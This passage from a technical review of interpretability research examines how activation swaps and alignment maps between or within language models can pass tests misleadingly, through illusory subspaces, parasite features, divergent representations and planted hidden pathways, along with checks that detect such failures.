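| Translated activations from a different question | 0.59 |
| Random vectors of the receiver's length | 0.00 |
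| Zeros | 0.25 |

Putting the receiver's own activations back through the same code left its accuracy unchanged, so the replacement procedure itself did no damage. Replacing them with zeros measured accuracy when the receiver gets no information at this layer. The unscaled translated activations gave exactly the same low accuracy, which makes sense because their average length was 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own activations. Zhang and Xin had trained the map on activations scaled to length one, so it had never learned the length of the receiver's activations.

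Correcting the length raised accuracy only to 0.76 percent, about three questions. The random vectors show that an arbitrary input of the right length is not enough. Shuffling the activations, so that the translated state came from a different question, lowered accuracy only to 0.59 percent. In some shuffled runs, 13 questions had no partner of the same length and received their own activations, but a cleaner version on the other 383 questions gave 0.52 percent. Zhang and Xin take the shuffled result as a sign that the right question's activations carry some remaining signal, but the gap between 0.76 and 0.59 percent is less than one question in 396, which is too small to support that.

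The apparent improvement from the small addition is uncertain, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.42 percentage points below the baseline to 1.26 above it.

A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees, so a translated vector of length 69 differs from the real one by about 16. That error is spread across every direction, and it could easily obscure a concept that accounts for a small part of the activation's variation. Repeating the error at every token would make the problem worse.

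The low baseline limits what the failure shows. The untouched receiver got only 35 of 396 questions right, and some of those were probably luck, since the scoring accepts a correct word anywhere in a long answer. In an audit of 65 answers that passed an even looser rule, only five answered the question. When the sender passed its information as text instead, accuracy was 8.33 percent, no better than with no help. A receiver that can barely do the task gains little from a smaller model's reasoning, however well the map works. The stronger finding is that replacement destroyed even the little ability the receiver had. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair, task, depth and type of map.

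The experiment replaced the whole state, so it did not test any particular concept. Replacing the whole state is an easier test than swapping one concept, and the map still failed.

### Comparing whole computations

Without naming any variable, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models solve a task in the same way in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make many variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, so every variant should still carry out the same computation. They measure the similarity of two sets of activations by how well a linear map turns one into the other, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If the two models compute the answer in the same way, neither similarity should be consistently higher, and the score, called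 congruity, is near 1. If each model always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

One test of the method used transformers built by hand to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

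Sun and Toneva then tested language models on a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method thus recovered the known grouping, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, a result Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

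This experiment moved no values between models. The interventions only created variants, and the comparison used a similarity measure, so models in a family could score high partly because they share training data and design. Pythia-160M and 410M, the pair in Zhang and Xin's failed transfer, both belong to the family whose models agreed on this task. The tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but together they are a reminder that two models can share an algorithm even when no simple linear map can carry a state from one to the other.

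In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. In each model they found the eight-dimensional subspace that held the answers in one language. Removing it while the model worked in the other language cut accuracy by 0.989, almost to zero. When they instead removed the subspace found in an independently trained model, accuracy fell by only 0.001. The two models' subspaces had an overlap of 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Without a map between the models, a subspace from one was no better than a random subspace in the other, even though both had learned the same task.

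Within a model, the two languages relied on the same subspace but represented the same numbers in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015 between matching answers. Addition alone does not determine which number is which, because doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14 and keeps every other sum true. There are 12,656 relabellings of this kind for 113 numbers. When the models also had to learn which of two numbers was larger, the relabellings no longer worked, and the similarity rose to 0.843. Removing a subspace can therefore show that two computations depend on it, but not that they represent the same values in the same way. Detecting a mismatch, such as 7 in one language corresponding to 14 in the other, requires swapping values between the languages and checking the result against a predicted answer.

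### How to read a failed swap

A swap between two models can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong site. Zhou and colleagues first tried replacing the activations at the last token in a single layer. Even when the French model received its own activations from another input, the predicted capital became only slightly more likely, so no map from the English model could have succeeded there. The site may also hold the concept only briefly, as in the transformers that recompute the count at every step. The easiest check is to swap the concept within the receiving model first. If that fails, a failed swap between models can't be used to judge the map.

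If the swap works within each model but not between them, the map is the most likely cause. It may be too restricted, or the experimenter may have fitted it to text in which the concept hardly varies. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on texts about the concepts. A more flexible map does not always work better. Zhou and colleagues' affine and neural-network maps had lower average errors than the rotations but were worse at matching a sentence to its translation.

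The two models may also encode the concept in forms that no linear map can convert, like the senders that store S and S³. Linear methods can even miss a concept within a single model. Csordás and colleagues showed in 2024 that recurrent networks can learn to store sequences with non-linear representations, and Engels and colleagues (2025) found language-model features that do not lie along single directions. Every subspace swap fails for such a concept, which can make it look as if the swaps were done at the wrong site. One sign of such an encoding would be that copying the complete activation at a token changes the answer as predicted, but copying any small subspace of it does not.

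Finally, the receiver may not use the concept and may instead solve the task another way, as GPT-2 and Pythia appear to do when they complete sentences about John and Mary. This explanation is the hardest to establish because the intervention must fail at every plausible site and with more than one kind of map. It is more convincing if the same map successfully transfers a different variable, since that shows the map works.

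Two of these explanations are easy to rule out in Zhang and Xin's experiment. They replaced a layer's entire state, so they could not have missed the right part of it, and the zeros show that the receiver depends on that state. The remaining explanations are that the map was faulty or that the smaller sender never computed what the larger receiver needs. Zhang and Xin suggest training future maps on what the receiver does with the translated state, which is how MAS trains its rotations.

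## Can a mapping pass although the receiving network does not use the concept?

A mapping can pass even if the receiving network does not use the concept. A swap test checks only whether writing a value at a site changes the output as predicted, and methods such as DAS search for directions that produce this result. The search may therefore combine a signal that later layers ignore with a direction that happens to control the answer. The swaps then succeed, although the network never uses that signal to choose its answer on ordinary inputs.

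### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a tiny network that outputs its input x to demonstrate the problem. Its three hidden neurons, h1, h2 and h3, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. The value of x reaches the output through h3. The neuron h1 also holds x but does not affect the output. The neuron h2 is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

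Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron from the source gives the correct output of 5. Swapping the strength along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two neurons, gives the same output. This swap adds 2 to each of them, so the neurons hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It works for every pair of inputs, although the third neuron still holds the base value, because the first neuron carries the input value and the second affects the output. Swapping either of them alone leaves the output at 1.

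Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads information about which of the two names comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that expands the residual stream into a larger set of neurons and then compresses it again. In GPT-2 small it compresses 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations, called its null space, cannot affect anything later.

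The researchers used DAS to look for the order of the names in the neurons of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100 percent, no preference remained on average, and above that the model tended to prefer the wrong name, as intended.

| What the swap copied | In the MLP (%) | In the residual stream (%) |
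|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, the learned direction kept most of its effect without its null-space part, and copying the whole activation had a similar effect. In the MLP, the direction lost more than two thirds of its effect without its null-space part, although copying that part alone had no effect. Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the model's original preference, so on ordinary inputs the MLP does not seem to pass on the order of the names.

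The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream, so its IIA would have been very low. Makelov and colleagues argue that the shift in preference still matters because several components often share a task, and three such shifts together would change the answer. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

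Copying the whole activation is a useful check because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If that approximation holds in the GPT-2 case, the rest of the MLP's activation must have contributed about −55 percent, cancelling the learned direction's effect. In their experiments, DAS directions had larger effects than copying the whole state, even at sites where the whole-state copy had no significant effect. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces.

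Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS, replied to Makelov's argument in 2024. As *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply, a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the null space of later layers, so the network may still use a direction that lies partly in that null space. The three-neuron network supports this. Even the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Removing the part that does not affect the output from either this direction or the illusory one leaves a direction proportional to (0, 2, 1), and swapping along it also gives 5. The null-space check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions.

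Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The GPT-2 result is therefore stronger evidence than the small example, and it rests on the fact that the whole activation does not have the effect, not only on the use of the null space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports another point from the reply, that whether such a case counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

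### Maps that can align anything

Sutter and colleagues (2025) also prove, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can align almost any network with any high-level model.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
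- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the high-level model in order.
- The network gives the correct answer on ordinary inputs.

The researchers consider these reasonable, and prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights.

The adding network illustrates the proof. Its neurons hold (−2, 4) on the base input (1, 1, 4) and (1.4, 5.2) on the source input (2, 3, 2). A nonlinear map could relabel the base activation as (1, 1) and the source activation as (2, 2), and give every other input its own pair of labels in the same way. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1), which no input produces, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. That activation could give an output of 9, as the model that adds x1 and x2 first predicts, or 6,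 as a model that adds x2 and x3 first predicts. The map itself supplies the answer, so a successful swap is not evidence of the order in which the network adds.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a search could find such maps in practice, using small invertible neural networks as the maps. They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA for the high-level model that computes the two equalities separately fell in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network computes the equalities disappeared. The nonlinear maps also reached an IIA above 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights. For the high-level model that remembers the first object, however, the IIA stayed near 50 percent, which the researchers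 attribute to the limited size of their maps.

They also used the John and Mary task with Pythia language models of four sizes. The high-level model had one variable, indicating which of the two names was repeated. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the nonlinear maps also aligned the variable with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. These networks break the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them, but a map can still supply the right answers on the swaps that the experimenters score.

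The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A large nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA before, during and after the model learned the task. Smaller nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA only later in training, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly with the model's own accuracy. Linear maps therefore seem to give a better measure of what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and they note that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy.

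One remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly. Otherwise, researchers can report how IIA rises with the complexity of the map, as they once did with probes, which raise the same difficulty. They can also test whether the map works on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. But passing on held-out data that resemble the training data is not enough, because many of their misleading maps did so.

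None of these remedies determines how flexible a map should be. A simple map can miss a concept, and a flexible one can find a concept that the network does not use. A practical baseline is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is little evidence that training produced the concept.

### Parasite features

The 2026 study by Sutter and colleagues shows that restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, although the network does not normally connect the two.

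Suppose an English language model has two neurons, g and n. Neuron g holds the gender of the subject, 3 for feminine and −3 for masculine, and no later layer uses it. Neuron n sets the number of the verb, which is plural if n is above 0 and singular otherwise. All the subjects are singular, such as "the man" or "the woman", so n is always −1. An experimenter proposes the false high-level model that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, and tests it by swapping the component of (g, n) along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 between inputs.

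For a masculine base (−3, −1) and a feminine source (3, −1), the strength rises by 6/√2. The swap therefore adds 3 to each neuron and gives (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural. The following results are for the reverse swap, with a feminine base and a masculine source, and for swaps between subjects of the same gender.

| Base subject | Source subject | Neurons (g, n) after the swap | Verb | Predicted verb |
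|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | (0, 2) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (0, −4) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Masculine | (−3, −1) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | (3, −1) | Singular | Plural |

If the experimenter tests only pairs that differ in gender, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1.00. A swap from one feminine subject to another reveals the mistake, because the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular. With equal numbers of all four kinds of pair, the IIA would be 0.75.

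Sutter and colleagues prove that parasites exist whenever a network meets three conditions. It must have a steering direction, along which strong positive values give one output and strong negative values the other. It must also have a discriminative direction, along which a gap separates the two classes of input. Finally, the classes must be far enough apart, compared with the variation within each class, for a single multiplier to turn differences between classes, but not differences within a class, into shifts that move the state across the steering threshold.

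To illustrate the third condition, suppose that g ranges from 2 to 4 for feminine subjects and from −4 to −2 for masculine ones. A linear map can multiply the difference in g by a constant and add the result to n. To turn a verb plural, the smallest difference between the genders, 4, must raise n by more than 1, so the multiplier must be above 0.25. Two feminine subjects can differ by up to 2, which must raise n by less than 1, so the multiplier must be below 0.5. Any multiplier between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore works.

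By the theorem, an invertible linear map can then make every swap pass, whether or not the network connects the two directions. In the theorem, a swap within a class succeeds if the output does not change. This criterion is right when the network already gives the high-level model's answer on ordinary inputs, but the English network does not do so for feminine subjects.

A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot choose the multiplier independently. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, one of which is that the classes must lie farther from the middle of the discriminative direction than the largest ordinary value along the steering direction plus the steering threshold.

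If a network does the task correctly, even swaps between inputs of the same class may not reveal that a mapping relies on a neuron the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and neuron c is 3 when the ones digits carry and −3 when they don't. c has no effect on later layers, which get the right answer by another route. A second neuron, t, is 0 on every input, but raising or lowering it by 3 would raise or lower the tens digit by one. For the base 27 + 64 = 91, which carries, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not, swapping the carry in the high-level model gives 81. In the network, swapping the component along the direction (1, 1) changes (c, t) from (3, 0) to (0, −3), and the answer also becomes 81. The reverse swap raises the tens digit by one, and swaps between two sums of the same class change nothing, as they should. The IIA is 1.00 over all pairs, although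 the network never uses c.

### Parasites in language models

Sutter and colleagues searched trained models for mappings that pass although the network does not use the concept. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. They swap one of these two coordinates.

Their first task was the absurd rule about gender and verbs, in the language model Pythia-1B. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences, making the swaps at the last token of the subject, and tested the maps on 50 more pairs. The maps made the verb follow the subject's gender, with the strongest effect in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The training included same-gender pairs, but their target was an unchanged output, so the failure of the feminine-to-feminine swap would not have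 lowered the score.

The same task worked in Qwen2-1.5B, where the more flexible maps again did better than rotations. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well. A rotation at that model's best layer made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other. Restricting a search to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent parasites in trained models.

Nobody would propose that rule as an account of English, so this parasite is harmless. The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99 percent of two-digit additions correctly, and the hypothesis, taken from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses a carry variable. Rotations could not align the model with this variable, but the more flexible maps could at several layers, and worked best at layer 20.

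This success is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry variable at this site that rotations had missed. The researchers also used the same kind of map to make the carry signal change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It succeeded for every amount, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, even though no sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when the ones digits carry.

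A third task used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked Llama for the sentiment. The researchers made the sentence's topic (entertainment or food), rather than its adjectives, control the answer. On held-out words, the swap made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

### Checking for a parasite

The first check is ablation, which means removing the mapped subspace and testing whether the network can still do the task. In the toy adding network, setting both c and t to 0 changes no answers. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found in Llama's layer 20, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 percent. Intervening on the subspace they had found was enough to change answers in the predicted way, but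 Llama could add almost as well without it.

This is strong evidence of a parasite but not proof, because language models can compensate for a missing component, and another part of the network may take over from a variable that the model ordinarily uses. Ablation also needs a task that the model can already do. It could not test the gender parasite because Pythia does not follow the absurd rule.

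The second check maps the output over the subspace. The researchers took points throughout the two-dimensional plane, moved a randomly chosen test input to each point and recorded how the output changed. If the network uses a feature, inputs of each class should already lie in the region that gives the corresponding output. This was true of ordinary subject-verb number agreement, where singular and plural subjects lay in the singular and plural regions. For both parasites, the two classes were clearly separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, and both classes lay in the region where it did not change.

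The toy English network would show the same pattern. Both genders have n = −1, so both lie in the singular region, and the boundary between the singular and plural regions is parallel to the line joining the two genders. The map shows that gender does not change the verb's number on ordinary inputs. The map is easy to read in two dimensions, but a concept that needs ten directions would require a different way of inspecting the outputs.

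These checks still leave some judgement to the experimenter. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite as a combination of two causally independent directions, but they use "causally independent" informally and suggest two signs of it. The directions may represent unrelated things, such as gender and verb number, or moving along the discriminative direction may not shift the boundary between the outputs. Neither sign is necessary. Carrying and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so in Llama the evidence for a parasite comes from the ablation, the output map and the success with other amounts. Llama may still represent a carry variable nonlinearly or at another site.

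Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case of parasites in which the discriminative direction lies in the null space and the steering direction is dormant. Other parasites need not have either property. For example, the model may use the gender signal for pronouns, and the direction for verb number is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject. A swap can therefore put the model in a state that it also reaches on other inputs, so checking whether the new activation looks unnatural may not expose the parasite.

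### The same failure between two networks

A mapping that passes although the receiver does not use the concept is easier to create between networks than within one, because the sender can supply the signal that distinguishes the concept's values. The receiver then needs only a direction that changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues looked for such mappings only within single networks, but the same geometry applies between networks.

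Suppose the sender learned an invented language in which feminine subjects take plural verbs. It stores gender as 2 for feminine and −2 for masculine, and chooses a plural verb when this value is above 0. The receiver is the English network with neurons g and n. A map that writes the sender's gender value into n passes every swap from the sender to the receiver. A feminine source sets n to 2 and makes the verb plural, while a masculine source sets it to −2 and makes the verb singular. The feminine-to-feminine swap now passes too, because the map overwrites n with 2 instead of adding a difference of zero. An experimenter who tested only this direction would conclude that gender has the same causal role in both networks, although the English network never uses gender to choose a verb.

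Copying values from the receiver into the sender reveals the mistake. Neuron n is −1 for both genders, so the sender gets the same value for masculine and feminine subjects and always produces a singular verb. Swapping n between two of the receiver's own runs also changes nothing. MAS includes both tests, so this map would fail.

MAS would not reject every parasite. Suppose the receiver is the adding network with neurons c and t, and the sender stores the carry as 1 or −1 and uses it to compute the tens digit. The receiver's strength along the diagonal is 3/√2 when the ones digits carry and −3/√2 when they don't, so multiplying the sender's value by 3/√2 puts the two networks on the same scale. Swapping values between the networks in either direction, or between runs of the same network, then gives the predicted result every time. All four scores are 1.00, even though the receiver computes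 the tens digit without using the mapped site.

The experimenter has to examine the receiver by itself to detect this parasite. Setting c and t to 0 leaves the receiver's answers correct, which would be unlikely if the site carried the only copy of the carry. Copying both neurons from the receiver's run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 changes c from 3 to −3 but leaves t at 0, so the answer stays at 91. If the receiver used a carry variable at this site, the answer would have changed to 81.

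## What can differ outside the tested swaps?

Even if a mapping passes its swaps, and even if checks confirm that the receiver's later layers use the mapped site on ordinary inputs, the evidence covers only the internal states that the swaps created and the outputs that the experimenter compared. The two networks can still handle the concept quite differently in other internal states or in outputs that were not compared.

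### Activations the network never produces

A swap combines a value from one run with everything else from another, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. Suppose the adding network only receives sums in which S and T differ by at most 1. Swapping S from a source run with S = 9 and T = 9 into a base run with S = 2 and T = 2 creates a state with S = 9 and T = 2, which no real input would produce. Researchers call such a state a divergent representation. The adding network would still output 11, because it only multiplies and adds. A network with nonlinear steps may respond to this state in a way it never responds to real inputs.

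*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to swap activations without creating states the network never produces. Suppose the network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the activation (r, 0) into the activation (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 · r, or about 1.41r, from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Both activations came from the same class, so even a swap that should change nothing can create a state the network never produces.

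They also prove that, in general, coordinate swaps stay inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS swaps coordinates after a rotation, so the same condition applies to the rotated coordinates. Related concepts will often violate this condition. No text about real cities describes one that is in both Japan and Europe, so swapping the country but not the continent between Tokyo and Paris creates a combination that nothing in its training would have led the model to produce.

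Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move activations from their natural values in language models with seven to eight billion parameters. They tested DAS, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and a method that adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They compared the altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. All three methods moved activations further than the baseline of natural variation. The researchers argue that the harm depends on what the network does with the unusual state and on what the experimenter claims, so they do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

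Some divergence is harmless because it stays within the behavioural null space, meaning that it doesn't change the output. Suppose a variable b is 3 when another variable, a, is high and 1 when a is low, and later layers check only whether b is positive. Swapping b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a new combination, but the output stays the same. The divergence doesn't undermine a claim about which variables drive the output, though it could mislead someone studying an intermediate step that responds to b's exact size.

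### Hidden pathways

Divergence is more serious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can influence the output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a three-unit circuit that takes four numbers, (a, b, c, d), as input. Each unit outputs the value of its formula if that value is positive, and 0 otherwise.

- Unit 1 computes 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5.
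- Unit 2 computes b − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes a + b − c − d.

The circuit answers A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention adds this difference to each B activation to change the answer to A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
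| A, natural: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, natural: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, natural: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, natural: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B activation, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B activation, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, as the experimenter predicted, but for the first B activation the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural activation of either class switches on. Someone who saw only the answers would take the result as evidence of how the circuit normally recognises A.

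When Grant and colleagues move the shifted activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations, the answer no longer changes. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect, but the check is too strict for their own circuit. Both shifted activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two natural A activations, where the units' outputs add up to 0. The check therefore also cancels the change in the second B activation, even though that change came from unit 1, which class A really uses. The network may not process a point between natural activations as it processes natural ones.

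An interchange intervention can fail in a similar way. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h1 − h2 + 0.5h3 + 0.5h4, and its sign determines the answer. On natural inputs h1 always equals h2, so they cancel and only h3 and h4 matter. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with output 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with output −1. Copying only h2 from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as the source's, even though h2 has no net effect on any natural input. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

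A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In one example, the circuit receives a number v from the context and chooses among three answers. Answer A scores unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3, answer B always scores 0.25, and answer C scores unit 3 + v − 1. The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. After the intervention on the first B activation, unit 3 outputs 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The circuit therefore answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above 0.75. On natural activations, unit 3 outputs 0, so C scores v − 1 and needs v above 1.25 to win.

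Someone who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would find perfect agreement. Grant and colleagues call the later switch to C a dormant behavioural change. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far interventions move activations and repeating the interventions in different contexts.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports how much its interventions changed activations in a Gemma 3 model. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Activations moved by similar amounts at the token positions compared, but intervening at only one position affected the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect could still come from a hidden pathway that responds only at that position.

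### Pulling swapped states towards natural ones

One remedy is to train the alignment so that swapped states resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, the loss that Grant had added to MAS for networks that one can record but not alter. After each swap, the high-level model specifies which values the new state should encode, such as S = 5 and T = 4. The experimenter finds natural inputs with those values and averages their activations to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the swapped state, the loss is

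L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

which falls as the swapped state approaches the target in position and direction. The experimenter multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

In the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter language model, small weights on the loss reduced the earth mover's distance while IIA held steady. The effect is clearest in a synthetic task with ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, where the researchers replaced the DAS loss with this loss and applied it only to the directions that carry the variables. The distance between swapped and natural states was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was nearly the same for both, at 0.999 and 0.997, so IIA alone would not have shown the difference between the two alignments.

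Alignments with less divergence also transferred better. Grant and colleagues split the classes into a tightly spaced and a widely spaced group, trained an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. The counterfactual latent loss gave a higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Across 30 alignments, the distance measured in training explained 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the untrained group. But a fall in distance as large as the one above would correspond to a gain in IIA of less than one percentage point.

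The loss needs natural activations that have the required combination of values. The language-model dataset had few, so the researchers generated additional inputs, but nobody could generate one for a city that is in both Japan and Europe. Averaging can also produce a bad target. In the three-unit circuit, for example, the average of the two A activations is the midpoint, which the circuit classifies as B. The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

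Another approach is to choose interventions that stay within the natural region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the activations and moves along it instead of in a straight line between two points. This method depends on how well the surface fits, and it rules out unfamiliar combinations that might be needed to separate two concepts.

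### Does distance reveal a hidden pathway?

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary language model succeed through hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks, choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject and choosing "he" or "she". Each planted unit switches on only above a threshold higher than any value it reaches on the test prompts, so the models behave the same on those prompts as before. If a successful intervention fails once the planted units are disabled, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

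Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two measures of distance to natural neighbours had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 in all four models, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change to the activation alter the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. A third measure, which adjusts for the natural spread of the activations, had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model, task and type of pathway. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this third measure to flag suspicious interventions. It labels a flagged intervention harmful if it also has a large effect,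 which successful swaps usually have.

Examining the model's activity after the intervention worked better. Liu and Chen rerun the model with every later neuron held within the range it has on natural prompts that get the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Among successful interventions, this measure had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. The AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when the pathway ran through 128 neurons that each stayed within its normal range, so that only their combination was unusual. A version that compares combinations of neurons had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but it stayed at chance for Qwen on the pronoun task.

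DAS also often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with pathways visible in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of its successful swaps relied mainly on those pathways. On verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 17 to 76 percent in the larger models. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 percent, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

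These numbers describe how DAS behaves when a convenient hidden pathway exists, not how common such pathways are. In the four original models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen, where about 30 percent of successes on verb agreement depended on such neurons when DAS had to avoid the model's main directions of variation. The same check caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted pathways that were visible in individual neurons, but no more than 2.6 percent of those that kept every neuron within its normal range. The low rate in ordinary models is therefore evidence only that DAS rarely relies on pathways visible in individual neurons.

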